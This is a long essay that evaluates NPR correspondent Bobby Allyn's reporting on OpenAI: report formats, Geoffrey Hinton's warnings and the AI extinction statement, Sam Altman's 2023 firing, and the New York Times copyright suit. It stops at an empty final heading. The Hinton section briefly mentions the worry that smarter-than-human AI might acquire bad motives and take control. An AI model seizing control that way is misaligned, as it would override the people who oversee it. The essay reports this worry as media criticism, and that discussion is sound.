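# Bobby Allyn's NPR reporting on OpenAI and the risks of AI

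## Bobby Allyn's job and the forms his reports take

Bobby Allyn is a technology correspondent at NPR, the US public radio network. He works from Los Angeles and, according to his Delaware Public Media biography, covers large technology companies, startups, social media, surveillance, litigation and artificial intelligence. Much of his AI reporting is about OpenAI: its board's firing of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, the copyright suits against it, and a dispute over a ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's. He has also reported on warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe, and on lawsuits over chatbots and children.

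Allyn's reports rest on different kinds of evidence. Some draw on public court filings, some draw on what people told him before it was public, and others explain news that was already out. Anyone using this work to learn about the risks of AI has to keep track of which is which, and a report's form is often the first clue.

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that Altman, Elon Musk and others founded in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Its leaders later added a for-profit arm to raise money, and Microsoft has invested more than $11 billion, according to The Information, a technology news site. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. Its success started the current race among AI companies.

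### From the courthouse to Silicon Valley

Allyn reported on the courts before he covered technology. After jobs at Nashville Public Radio and at newspapers in Oregon and Tennessee, he spent more than four years at WHYY, Philadelphia's public radio station. He covered corruption trials, law enforcement and criminal justice policy there, according to a Talking Biz News report on his move to the technology beat. He also helped lead NPR's reporting on Bill Cosby's two criminal trials. His investigative work included a story on how the federal government was quietly hiring debt-collection law firms to go after the homes of people who had defaulted on student loans. NPR then employed him as a general assignment reporter in Washington before sending him to San Francisco.

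Court reporting is useful background for Allyn's coverage of AI companies. Court reporters routinely separate what a complaint alleges from what a judge or jury has found, and a good deal of what the public knows about OpenAI first came out in litigation.

One of his first big technology stories was the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. *Bobby Allyn*, the New York station WNYC's running list of his reports, shows that he was covering the case by September 2021. A segment that month examined why other technology executives accused of wrongdoing had avoided criminal charges. In January 2022 he reported the guilty verdict on four counts. He later covered Musk's takeover of Twitter and the long fight between TikTok and US regulators.

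Allyn covered AI alongside the rest of his beat. On May 30, 2023, WNYC listed an Allyn item on Holmes reporting to prison and another on an open letter that ranked the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The 20 items listed between mid-May and early July of that year include five on AI, two of which are versions of the same story about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. A later run of 20, starting at the end of December 2023, also includes five on AI, and four on TikTok. The proportions are rough, because the lists cover only what one station carried and the later one has no items between May 2024 and February 2025. Still, AI seems to have been a regular subject for Allyn in those years, though a minority of his work.

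Allyn's AI stories range widely. In January 2024 he reported on the growing number of legal challenges against AI developers, and in February on AI agents, software that carries out errands for its user. That May he covered OpenAI's review of its policy on erotica, then its new model GPT-4o, which could talk and laugh in a humanlike voice. WNYC lists all of these reports. Later that month, *Will AI search engines lead to the death of the website?* (2024) covered publishers' fear that AI search would drain their traffic. Most of these stories concern what a product does or whom it might hurt financially, and few are about catastrophic risk.

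### Four forms of report

NPR puts out Allyn's work in four forms, and they differ a good deal in how much evidence they can hold.

A two-way is a radio conversation in which a host questions a reporter about a story. The reporter talks instead of reading a script, and so tends to summarize the evidence. In *Covering the wild world of prediction markets* (2026), a two-way from September, host Joel Rose asked Allyn how betting sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket might affect the midterm elections. Allyn said that someone could spread a false story to move the odds and then cash out, an election worker could slow or skew a count, or a campaign could bet on the strength of its private polling. On the last point he added firmer evidence, that the sites had already suspended candidates for betting on themselves. He attributed the fears to "election integrity experts and others" and to "many folks",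 but he named no experts and mentioned nobody who thinks the fears are overblown, so listeners get little idea of how many experts are worried or how much.

The loose format of a two-way lets a reporter explain how he knows something. Allyn told Rose how he had broken the news that the Justice Department was investigating former congressman George Santos over bets on Kalshi. A source with ties to the company hinted that a former elected official had bet on attending an event where President Trump would speak. Allyn searched Kalshi's attendance markets and found one on the State of the Union address, then found traders on the chat service Discord complaining that Santos had misled them. The source confirmed the name. Allyn then went to officials at the Justice Department and at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, who told him they had opened an investigation. A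 tip, a check against public records and official confirmation are strong evidence together, and news stories rarely describe all of these steps in full.

A produced radio feature is scripted. The host reads an introduction, and the reporter narrates between recorded clips of other people. In *What is 'Google Zero' and what could it mean for the web?* (2025), Steve Inskeep introduces the idea of a search that ends without a click, Allyn explains the AI summaries that Google puts above its results, and interview clips advance the argument. Listeners hear the sources in their own voices, which they often can't in a two-way. But clips take time, so a feature has room for only a few people and little detail about each.

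The newscast item is the shortest form, usually well under a minute inside an hourly bulletin. It has room for the event, one attributed claim and perhaps a few words of recorded speech, but not for an explanation of why a warning about AI might be right or wrong.

Web articles give Allyn the most room for detail. *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025), a long one, covers the fear that companies are spending far more on AI than they will ever earn back. It includes a financing scheme that would be hard to follow by ear. The investment firm Blue Owl borrowed $27 billion for a data center in Louisiana, and lease payments from Meta, Facebook's parent company, back the debt. Meta owns 20 percent of the entity that holds the data center and gets all of its computing power, but the loan stays off Meta's balance sheet. If the bubble bursts and the center shuts down,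 Meta owes Blue Owl a multibillion-dollar payment. Allyn also described a $100 billion deal in which the chipmaker Nvidia funds data centers for OpenAI, which then fills them with Nvidia's chips. Critics of such deals argue that when a supplier pays its own customer, demand looks larger than it is.

That much space let Allyn quote people on both sides by name. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House adviser David Sacks deny that there is a bubble, while the economist Daron Acemoglu and the investor Paul Kedrosky think the industry is overselling itself. Allyn also noted that one of the pessimists, the hedge-fund investor Michael Burry, has a mixed record of predicting crashes. Still, Allyn's own framing leans toward doubt. He pointed out early on that the people dismissing the fears have the most to gain from the spending, and he wrote "There is reason to be skeptical"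 about the companies' revenue hopes.

The article also shows the limits of attributing a claim. Kedrosky said that the pace of improvement in AI had "more or less ground to a halt", and Allyn quoted him without a reply from anyone who builds or tests the models. Progress in 2026 has shown that the claim was plainly wrong. The worry about debt doesn't depend on it, since companies can overbuild even when their technology is improving quickly.

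The same reporting often appears in more than one form. In January 2026 Allyn published *They quit their day jobs to bet on current events* (2026), a web article that focused on a 25-year-old former financial risk analyst who estimated that he spent about 100 hours a week on prediction markets. Four days later, Allyn's radio feature under the same headline began with the same man. Anyone who treats each NPR story as an independent report of a fact may therefore count the same reporting twice.

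### Station copies and transcripts

NPR's member stations are separate organizations that broadcast its programs and republish its stories on their own websites. Many readers read Allyn's work there and never see NPR's own page. The copies vary in quality. KWBU, a Texas station, has only a one-sentence summary of the May 2024 story on AI search and a line about its author. NHPR, New Hampshire's public radio network, has an old biography that still describes Allyn as a business reporter in San Francisco. Stations also add appeals for donations, which have become more urgent since Congress ended federal funding for public media.

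Stations' copies of the same NPR story occasionally differ in wording. In March 2025 Allyn reported on a ruling in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. Connecticut Public's copy of the story, *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025), quotes an OpenAI lawyer calling ChatGPT "a large language model", but in Michigan Public's copy the lawyer calls it a "large language mode". The same typo appears in *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025), which Allyn had written two months earlier. Probably the quotation was copied from the older article with the typo, and a later correction reached Connecticut Public but not Michigan Public. This typo is harmless, but a correction of substance could also fail to reach some stations.

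Transcripts of radio pieces need more caution. NPR states in an attached notice that a contractor produces the text "on a rush deadline", that NPR may revise it later, and that the audio is the authoritative record. In the transcript of the September 2026 two-way, for example, Allyn's source describes Santos as "formally an elected official", where the sense requires "formerly". Much of what Allyn has said on air about OpenAI survives in writing only in such transcripts, so an odd word in one may be the typist's mistake.

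### Who covers AI at NPR

Allyn's reports are only part of NPR's AI coverage, which is spread across several desks. Chloe Veltman of the Culture Desk wrote *In a first-of-its-kind decision* (2025), about a ruling for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in a copyright suit that a group of authors had brought. She also covered authors' unease after Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with them, in *Authors wary of content ownership despite court ruling on Anthropic case* (2026). Geoff Brumfiel of the science desk and the correspondent Shannon Bond discussed fake video in *2025 has seen an explosion of AI-generated slop* (2025). The political reporter Deepa Shivaram covered voters' reaction to the buildings that house AI computers, in *The rise of data centers is becoming a midterm issue for voters* (2026).

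These reporters' beats overlap. Days after Allyn's feature on Google's AI summaries, Ruwitch (2025), another NPR correspondent, reported on a travel website that had lost much of its traffic to the summaries.

Reporters other than Allyn covered major OpenAI stories in 2026. Rachael Myrow of the San Francisco station KQED contributed to NPR's account of Altman's testimony in May in Musk's suit over the company's shift toward profit. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, published in November, Huo (2026) compared Altman's promise of "employee level" access for outside safety researchers with a pilot program that looked much more restrictive. That story addresses AI safety about as directly as anything NPR has run on the company.

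Allyn was busy with other subjects. In September 2026, Rose introduced him as NPR's tech correspondent and described the Santos scoop as one of many stories he had recently filed on prediction markets. He was still writing about AI in November 2025, when the bubble article came out, and NPR's biography of him continues to list AI as part of his beat. Most likely, he found a new subject within a wide beat.

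### Microsoft's support for NPR

NPR's story on Altman's testimony, which Michigan Public republished as *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, ends with a one-line disclosure: "Microsoft is a financial supporter of NPR." Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and was a defendant in the case, so the disclosure was clearly relevant to readers.

Allyn's own stories raise the same issue, and station copies of three of them lack the line. In January 2025 he described Microsoft as OpenAI's largest investor and quoted its lawyers at some length. The March 2025 article calls Microsoft OpenAI's financial backer, and the bubble article lists it as one of the four companies set to spend around $400 billion on AI that year.

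A station might have dropped the disclosure when copying an article, though that looks unlikely for the March article. Michigan Public kept the disclosure on the Altman story but has none on Allyn's, and Connecticut Public's copy has none either. Perhaps NPR applies its rule unevenly, or Microsoft may not have been a supporter in early 2025, since the disclosure gives no dates. The January article gives little reason to think the money softened Allyn's reporting. He put the publishers' accusation that Microsoft was profiting from their journalism well ahead of the company's reply, then explained that damages could run to billions of dollars.

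## Explaining the news on air: warnings of AI catastrophe and the firing of Sam Altman

In the last week of May 2023, Allyn reported on two warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. The first came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known as the godfather of AI, who had recently left Google and begun to speak out. The second was a one-sentence public statement about the risk of human extinction, which Hinton also signed. Six months later, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and Allyn spent a week trying to explain why. People were still arguing about these events when he reported on them, and later evidence makes it possible to check some of what he said.

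### Hinton's warning

NPR broadcast Allyn's feature on Hinton on Saturday, May 27, as *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023). It ran again on Sunday as *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI* (2023), with a different host but otherwise the same script.

Hinton warned that people might soon build things smarter than themselves, which "might get bad motives and take control". Allyn explained that Hinton had changed his mind partly because a chatbot he was testing at Google seemed to understand a joke, which unsettled him. Hinton also came to think that AI might outperform people in perhaps five years, rather than the 30 to 50 he had long assumed. Five years from then is 2028, and after the progress of 2026 that estimate looks much less wild than it must have seemed to many listeners.

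A short timeline doesn't show that AI would turn against people. In the clips, Hinton didn't explain why a smarter system would have bad motives or how it would take control, and neither did Allyn. Allyn spent more time on Hinton's credentials. He explained that in 2012 Hinton and two students built a neural network, a system loosely modeled on the brain, that could learn from many photos to tell a flower from a dog, and that tools such as ChatGPT are based on this work. This background gives listeners a reason to take Hinton seriously but does little to help them judge whether he is right.

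Straight after the clip about bad motives, Allyn replaced the danger with a milder one. He told listeners that Hinton "isn't talking about a robot invasion of the White House", but about something more like disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections. Disinformation comes from people misusing AI, whereas Hinton had just been talking about AI with motives of its own. Hinton may well have raised both dangers in the interview, but he doesn't use one to explain the other in any clip. The next clip begins "This isn't just a science fiction problem", which seems, in that position, to refer to elections. Three days later NPR used what sounds like a longer cut of the same recording, in which the science fiction line comes right after the warning about AI taking control.

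No sceptic speaks in the feature. The closest thing to disagreement is Hinton's refusal to sign an earlier open letter, because he thought the research would continue in China. That letter dated from March and asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, as Vanessa Romo reported for NPR the same week as the feature in *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023). Allyn misdated the letter to the previous month and described it as a call for "a pause on AI research", so a listener could easily have concluded that 30,000 people wanted to stop all AI research.

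### The statement on extinction

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including Altman and the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind. Allyn discussed it that day with host Mary Louise Kelly in *Mitigating the risk of AI should be a global priority, open letter says* (2023).

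Allyn told Kelly that "many notable serious people" had signed the statement, but he also called it "pretty alarmist" and its language "pretty over-the-top", and compared the moment to an episode of the dystopian TV series *Black Mirror*. He mentioned sceptics only briefly, saying that "other experts" thought nobody should be "freaking out" about extinction yet. He didn't name them or give their reasons, so the strongest doubts in the segment are his own.

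Allyn thought the extreme wording was meant to get attention and wake up policymakers. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a somewhat different purpose, which was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. Signers could hope to alarm politicians and still mean what they signed, but Allyn's reading makes it too easy to treat "extinction" as a figure of speech.

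Allyn's explanation of P(doom) has a similar problem, because he defined the term as a probability and then used it for different kinds of harm. People who work on AI safety use it for the probability that a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Allyn said that for some experts P(doom) is AI taking over a power grid, for others mass job loss, and for others the misinformation already spreading on social media. He gave nobody's actual number. Experts do disagree about which harms matter most, but they also disagree enormously about how likely extinction is, and his explanation leaves that out.

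Allyn was more pointed about Altman's motives. Altman had urged Congress to regulate AI, but when the European Union began debating the details of its AI Act, he warned that OpenAI might be unable to comply and might have to leave. Allyn offered what he called "the cynical take", that technology executives ask for rules to look good, knowing that little may come of it. That was fair to raise about Altman, but it is a much weaker objection to Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google, and it doesn't bear on whether the risk is real.

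Romo's web article, to which Allyn contributed, included an argument missing from the two-way. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponization as urgent risks, and said that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He thought it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. His argument addresses the suspicion that talk of extinction is a distraction. But Romo named no sceptic either, so NPR's audience heard the warning from named people and the doubts mostly from Allyn.

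### A nonprofit board with the power to fire

The tension between safety and business came up again that November, inside OpenAI. Allyn's fullest account of how the company worked is *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023), a web article published under his byline on Oregon Public Broadcasting's site on November 24.

A nonprofit like OpenAI has no owners. Its directors owe their loyalty to its mission, and one of their main jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to a jury in May 2026, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. (Schizer was a paid witness for Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but this part of his testimony is ordinary nonprofit law.)

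According to Allyn, the trouble started in 2018, when Musk left the board and withdrew his funding. OpenAI's leaders also increasingly saw that advanced AI would need an immense amount of expensive computing power. A year later, OpenAI created a for-profit arm whose investors could earn profits only up to a cap, with anything above it going back into the company. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization, and Microsoft got no seat on it despite committing $13 billion.

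In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, chairman Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Decisions needed a simple majority. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out that four people could therefore remove the chief executive of one of the world's most important companies.

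Allyn wrote that the board had "complete, unchecked power" to fire Altman. Formally, that was about right, but the directors depended on a staff and an investor who could take their work and money elsewhere, and within five days they had to agree to his return.

### From the firing to the return

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that it had fired Altman because he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. NPR's first web article, which survives as Michigan Public's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman for lack of candor with company* (2023), has no Allyn byline. The text probably came from the Associated Press, since it discloses the agency's own licensing deal with OpenAI. OpenAI refused to say what Altman had been less than candid about.

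Allyn's first report on the crisis was an on-air conversation with Scott Detrow the next day, *Chat GPT-maker Open AI fires founder Sam Altman*. He stated as fact that the board had fired Altman immediately, that the news had surprised investors, employees and Altman himself, and that the technology chief, Mira Murati, would take over temporarily. He quoted the board's charge against Altman and said what Altman had done wrong was "something we just can't answer right now".

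Allyn then reported that, according to his sources, Altman and the board had disagreed shortly before the firing over how to balance keeping products safe with releasing them quickly, and some directors thought Altman was playing down the risk to society. Allyn said he had "not confirmed" that this dispute triggered the firing. He added that it was "the chatter of the tech industry", which could make the theory sound stronger, although people repeating the same rumor aren't independent sources. In the transcript, he also credits "the same sources" without having mentioned any before, perhaps because an editor cut something. A listener can't tell whether these people were close to the directors, to Altman or to investors, and each group had a different interest in the story.

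In that conversation, Allyn called OpenAI "sort of an arm of Microsoft" because of the $13 billion. That was wrong, or at least very loose. Six days later he wrote that Microsoft could do nothing to stop the firing, which better describes their relationship at the time.

Allyn was less cautious about the cause on Monday. In *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023), he wrote that the board had removed Altman "over an apparent rift" about balancing safety with the push to release powerful tools. He kept the word "apparent" but dropped the sources and the warning that he hadn't confirmed the link. He also stated as fact that some directors had become concerned about Altman rushing out products without reckoning with the risks.

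But OpenAI had already told its staff over the weekend that the firing had nothing to do with "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and came from a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board, according to Fortune (2023). Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, also denied that the board had removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported. Shear's post may have come too late for Allyn's article, but the staff message came in time and Allyn left it out. Neither denial settled the matter, since the company had good reason to calm people down, but readers still needed to know that it disputed the leading theory.

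The headline about Microsoft was also soon out of date. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, who had quit in protest, but a staff revolt soon led to Altman's return to OpenAI. *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave over CEO Sam Altman's firing* (Kerr, 2023) covered the revolt for NPR that Monday, and Allyn later reported that 702 of 770 employees, or 91 percent, had committed to leaving unless Altman returned. They also demanded a new board. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, changed sides.

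On November 22, in *With Sam Altman back as CEO, what's next for OpenAI*, Allyn told host Ari Shapiro that Altman was returning under a new board that included the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. He was again cautious about the cause of the firing, saying "we don't know why Altman was ousted in the first place." He said an outside firm would investigate and might provide some clarity.

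Yet in the same conversation Allyn gave his own explanation for the firing. He said OpenAI's odd structure had "played a major part" because it had created two tribes, "the nonprofit idealists and the race-to-the-finish-line techies", with Altman in the second. He cited nobody for this. Two days later, in the article on OpenAI's origins, he described the same tribes but said Altman had "tried to thread the needle" between them by releasing new tools to small groups first. The second version is fairer to Altman, but it weakens Allyn's explanation, because if Altman was already a compromise between the two camps, the split alone doesn't explain why the board wanted to remove him that week.

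The article has more evidence than the on-air conversation. Allyn cited "sources close to the discussions" on a clash over commercializing too quickly, and quoted an anonymous letter in which former employees asked the board to examine whether Altman was putting products and fundraising ahead of the mission. He also repeated that the board had never explained itself. The dangers he listed were disinformation, job losses and impersonation. He did not mention extinction, the subject of the statement Altman had signed in May.

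Technology reporter Kara Swisher disputed the story of a conflict between safety and speed. She called it "a false dichotomy" on CNN, because Altman had talked about AI's problems more than most people in the industry. Slashdot's *Does OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama?* presented her objection alongside Allyn's article.

### Why the board fired Altman

In an outside investigation, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the board fired Altman because of a loss of trust between him and the directors, not because of concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development" or the company's finances. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

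The client was a committee of the new board, whose members had an interest in closing the matter, and OpenAI released only the summary. The summary doesn't explain what destroyed the trust. It does find, to Altman's disadvantage, that the board's original statement, with its charge about candor, accurately described the directors' reasons.

The former directors agree on that point, though they had lost their seats and had reason to defend their decision. They testified in the suit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the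 board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Murati, who hadn't been on the board, gave similar evidence. She said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman rejected this description under oath. The trial didn't settle who was right because a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

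Safety still played a part in the firing, because the directors distrusted some of Altman's statements about it. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarizes an excerpt about the firing from *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book on Altman. According to the summary, the directors discovered that Altman had misrepresented the safety approvals for improvements to GPT-4 and hadn't told them about a test that Microsoft had run in India. Toner has said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-published a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), the directors were already discussing whether to fire him.

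A nonprofit board with three outside members has to rely heavily on what the chief executive tells it. McCauley testified that the directors were losing confidence in their oversight just as "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". On this evidence, they fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, not because he wanted to release a product they thought too dangerous. Safety was one of the subjects on which they most needed to be able to believe him. That also helps explain the WilmerHale finding, although the lawyers seem to have ruled out safety too categorically, given the directors' own accounts.

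Allyn's sources may well have been right that Altman and the board argued over safety and speed, but that argument doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the firing. The board gave the better explanation on the first day, but worded it so vaguely that Allyn and nearly everyone else looked for another. His account of OpenAI's structure explains well how four people could remove Altman, but is much weaker on why they did.

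The November 18 two-way was sound reporting for a day when the directors weren't talking. In a few minutes, Allyn reported the firing, what the board had said, who was taking over and what theory was going around. He couldn't establish the motive, which only four people knew for certain, and he had no time to explain who his sources were or how they knew. The most useful thing he said about the theory was that he hadn't confirmed it, but he left that warning out of his next article.

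## Reporting from court records: copyright, harm to children and regulation

Court records gave Allyn a more reliable basis for reporting than the talk around Altman's firing, because anyone can check his articles against the documents. But the documents vary in what they prove. A complaint shows that someone has sued and what they allege, not that the allegations are true. At a hearing on a motion, lawyers argue, usually without witness testimony. A ruling may decide the whole case or only whether it can continue. Allyn mostly makes clear who is alleging what. He is less careful about what a hearing or ruling could decide, and NPR's headlines tend to emphasize the largest possible outcome.

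### The Times sues

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, after licensing talks with OpenAI failed. Allyn covered the suit that day in an NPR web article, *'New York Times' sues ChatGPT creator OpenAI, Microsoft, for copyright infringement*, and in an on-air conversation with Ari Shapiro.

In *'New York Times' sues over AI using its articles without permission*, Allyn explained that a chatbot "hoovers up vast amounts of material from the internet" and that this text informs all of its answers. That is a fair summary of training data, but it leaves out how training changes the model. According to the publishers' account, which Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York set out in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI copied articles into datasets, converted the text into numbers and fed passages to the model. It then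 adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model got better at predicting the next word. A trained model can use those parameters to produce answers without looking anything up in the original articles.

Allyn told Shapiro that the worst outcome for OpenAI would be an order to destroy "the dataset that ChatGPT is built on", and that many experts didn't know how ChatGPT could function without it. But a trained model still works after its training data is deleted. According to DW's *ChatGPT*, the Times had asked for the more drastic remedy of destroying ChatGPT itself and other models. Allyn reported this correctly a week later, when he told Mary Louise Kelly that the Times wanted OpenAI to destroy any models that used its work. By January 2025 he was again talking about destroying the dataset rather than the models.

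OpenAI's defense is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, which OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists as the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. In *Artificial intelligence faces more legal challenges*, Allyn gave Kelly's listeners two tests, whether the copier turns the original into something new and whether the new thing competes with it. This was a sensible simplification, since those questions matter most in this case. A year later he presented the second test as a strict requirement, writing that the new work "cannot compete with the original". Competition counts heavily against a fair use defense, but judges weigh it with the other factors.

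The only expert on air in the Kelly conversation was Ed Klaris, a former general counsel of The New Yorker, who said "You can't just go and steal huge archives". Allyn himself summarized OpenAI's position fairly, but listeners heard no lawyer who thought the company might win. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training their models. The Times replies that the authors in those cases didn't show that AI output competed with their books, and that a New York court should follow higher courts rather than the California judges, as Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) explained.

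### What the hearing and the ruling could decide

Allyn next reported from the hearing on January 14, 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft had filed motions to dismiss. To decide such a motion, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether they would support a valid legal claim. Allyn wrote that the judge would either clear the case for trial "or toss it", under a headline with the warning that ChatGPT's future could be at risk.

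Much less was at stake in the hearing, because the companies had asked Stein to throw out only some of the claims. On direct copyright infringement, the heart of the case, OpenAI objected only to claims about its conduct in 2019 and 2020, which it said had come too late, and to one publisher's claim about abridged versions of its articles. If OpenAI had won every point, it would still have faced claims over its later copying. The morning after the hearing, in *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court for copyright infringement*, Allyn told Steve Inskeep that the case would be "the first test" of whether mass scraping was legal. That may have been a reasonable description of the lawsuit, but Stein couldn't settle the question by ruling on the January motions.

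On March 26 Stein let most of the case proceed. Allyn's NPR article begins with the judge rejecting OpenAI's request to "toss out" the suit, which repeats the January mistake. The second paragraph more accurately reports that Stein narrowed the case but kept the main infringement claims. Stein hadn't yet released his reasons, so Allyn couldn't explain which parts he had dismissed.

The Southern District of New York opinion followed on April 4. Stein dismissed the publishers' unfair competition claims and some of their claims about the removal of copyright notices. He also dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*, that ChatGPT's abridgments of its articles infringed its copyright. He found that the abridgments weren't similar enough to the originals. Allyn had reported that the publishers mainly feared that chatbots would summarize the news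 so well that people would stop visiting news sites. Copyright protects an article's wording but not the facts in it, so a chatbot could draw readers away from news sites without infringing.

### Copied articles and prompts

The Times's most striking evidence was a set of ChatGPT outputs that reproduced its articles word for word. Allyn reported both this evidence and the reply from OpenAI's lawyer Joseph Gratz that the Times had needed an enormous number of queries to get the outputs. Inskeep was less careful, telling listeners that the Times types in the first few words and "the entire article comes back", as though nobody disputed it. Allyn then supplied OpenAI's answer.

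The argument over the prompts went on for years. In March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court to make the Times hand over the prompts used to produce its exhibit of copied articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

Much better evidence came out that September, when both sides asked Stein to decide major questions without a trial. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim copying from the publishers' works. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. They also tried to force the models to copy, using more than 250 million prompts and some models unavailable to the public. They got partial copies of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works they tested, and on average less than 4.4 percent of the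 text of each.

These figures come from OpenAI, which had an incentive to pick flattering ones. One worry is that the company had added a filter to block copied text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversation logs from before the filter. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reported that the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations. The 108 million presumably combines the two sets of logs, and the rate is still tiny.

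So the models could reproduce some of the Times's text, as the newspaper claimed, but ordinary users almost never see it happen, as Gratz said. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reported in July that the publishers have asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence and are holding back their arguments about ChatGPT's output until Stein decides that request. OpenAI complains that the publishers' lawyers failed to disclose that they funded a key study, which the publishers have since withdrawn.

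The publishers object both to ChatGPT reproducing their articles verbatim and to OpenAI copying whole articles for training, so their case doesn't depend on verbatim output.

### Adding web pages to an answer

The best part of Allyn's January 2025 article is a short passage on retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches text from the web and uses it to write an answer. He explained that this technique can bring news stories into ChatGPT's output even if they were missing from the training data. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the New York Daily News, told the judge that the technique "allows for free riding".

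OpenAI's September filing describes how ChatGPT searches the web. ChatGPT turns a user's question into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which returns links with short extracts. The model picks the pages that look relevant, requests their content and writes an answer with links to its sources. This lets it look up when the Museum of Modern Art opens today, even though its training ended months ago.

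The distinction matters because one of OpenAI's better arguments about training doesn't apply to retrieval. More than 95 percent of the Times works in the case date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds from before 1981. OpenAI argues that training on old news can't reduce demand for today's, but retrieval lets ChatGPT answer questions using today's news. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made a similar distinction when it asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It thinks training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely isn't.

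On retrieval, OpenAI says ChatGPT takes facts from the pages and not their wording, and that more than 96 percent of the alleged copies were only Bing's short extracts. It also points out that publishers could block its software with a simple instruction on their sites, and that the Times waited nearly a year to do so. OpenAI treats the delay as permission, which seems a stretch, because a delay doesn't clearly show that a publisher agreed.

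Both uses raise the question of market harm. An economist hired by OpenAI found that people who took up ChatGPT didn't visit the publishers' sites any less, and the Times has a record number of subscribers. The publishers cite Microsoft's internal records, which show that people click through to the publishers' sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search, though the figures are blacked out in the public version of their brief. They also argue that AI could flood the market, and calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800.

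The two sides disagree about which losses count as well as how large they are. OpenAI says copyright law offers no remedy when a reader skips the Times because ChatGPT has already supplied the facts, since nobody owns facts. The publishers say that a product built from their articles to answer the same readers' questions is a substitute. Allyn identified market substitution as an important issue in March 2025, but he presented it as a question of whether chatbots and newspapers compete. They clearly do at least some of the time, and the harder question is whether that competition involves anything copyright protects.

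### Billions of dollars and the destruction of ChatGPT

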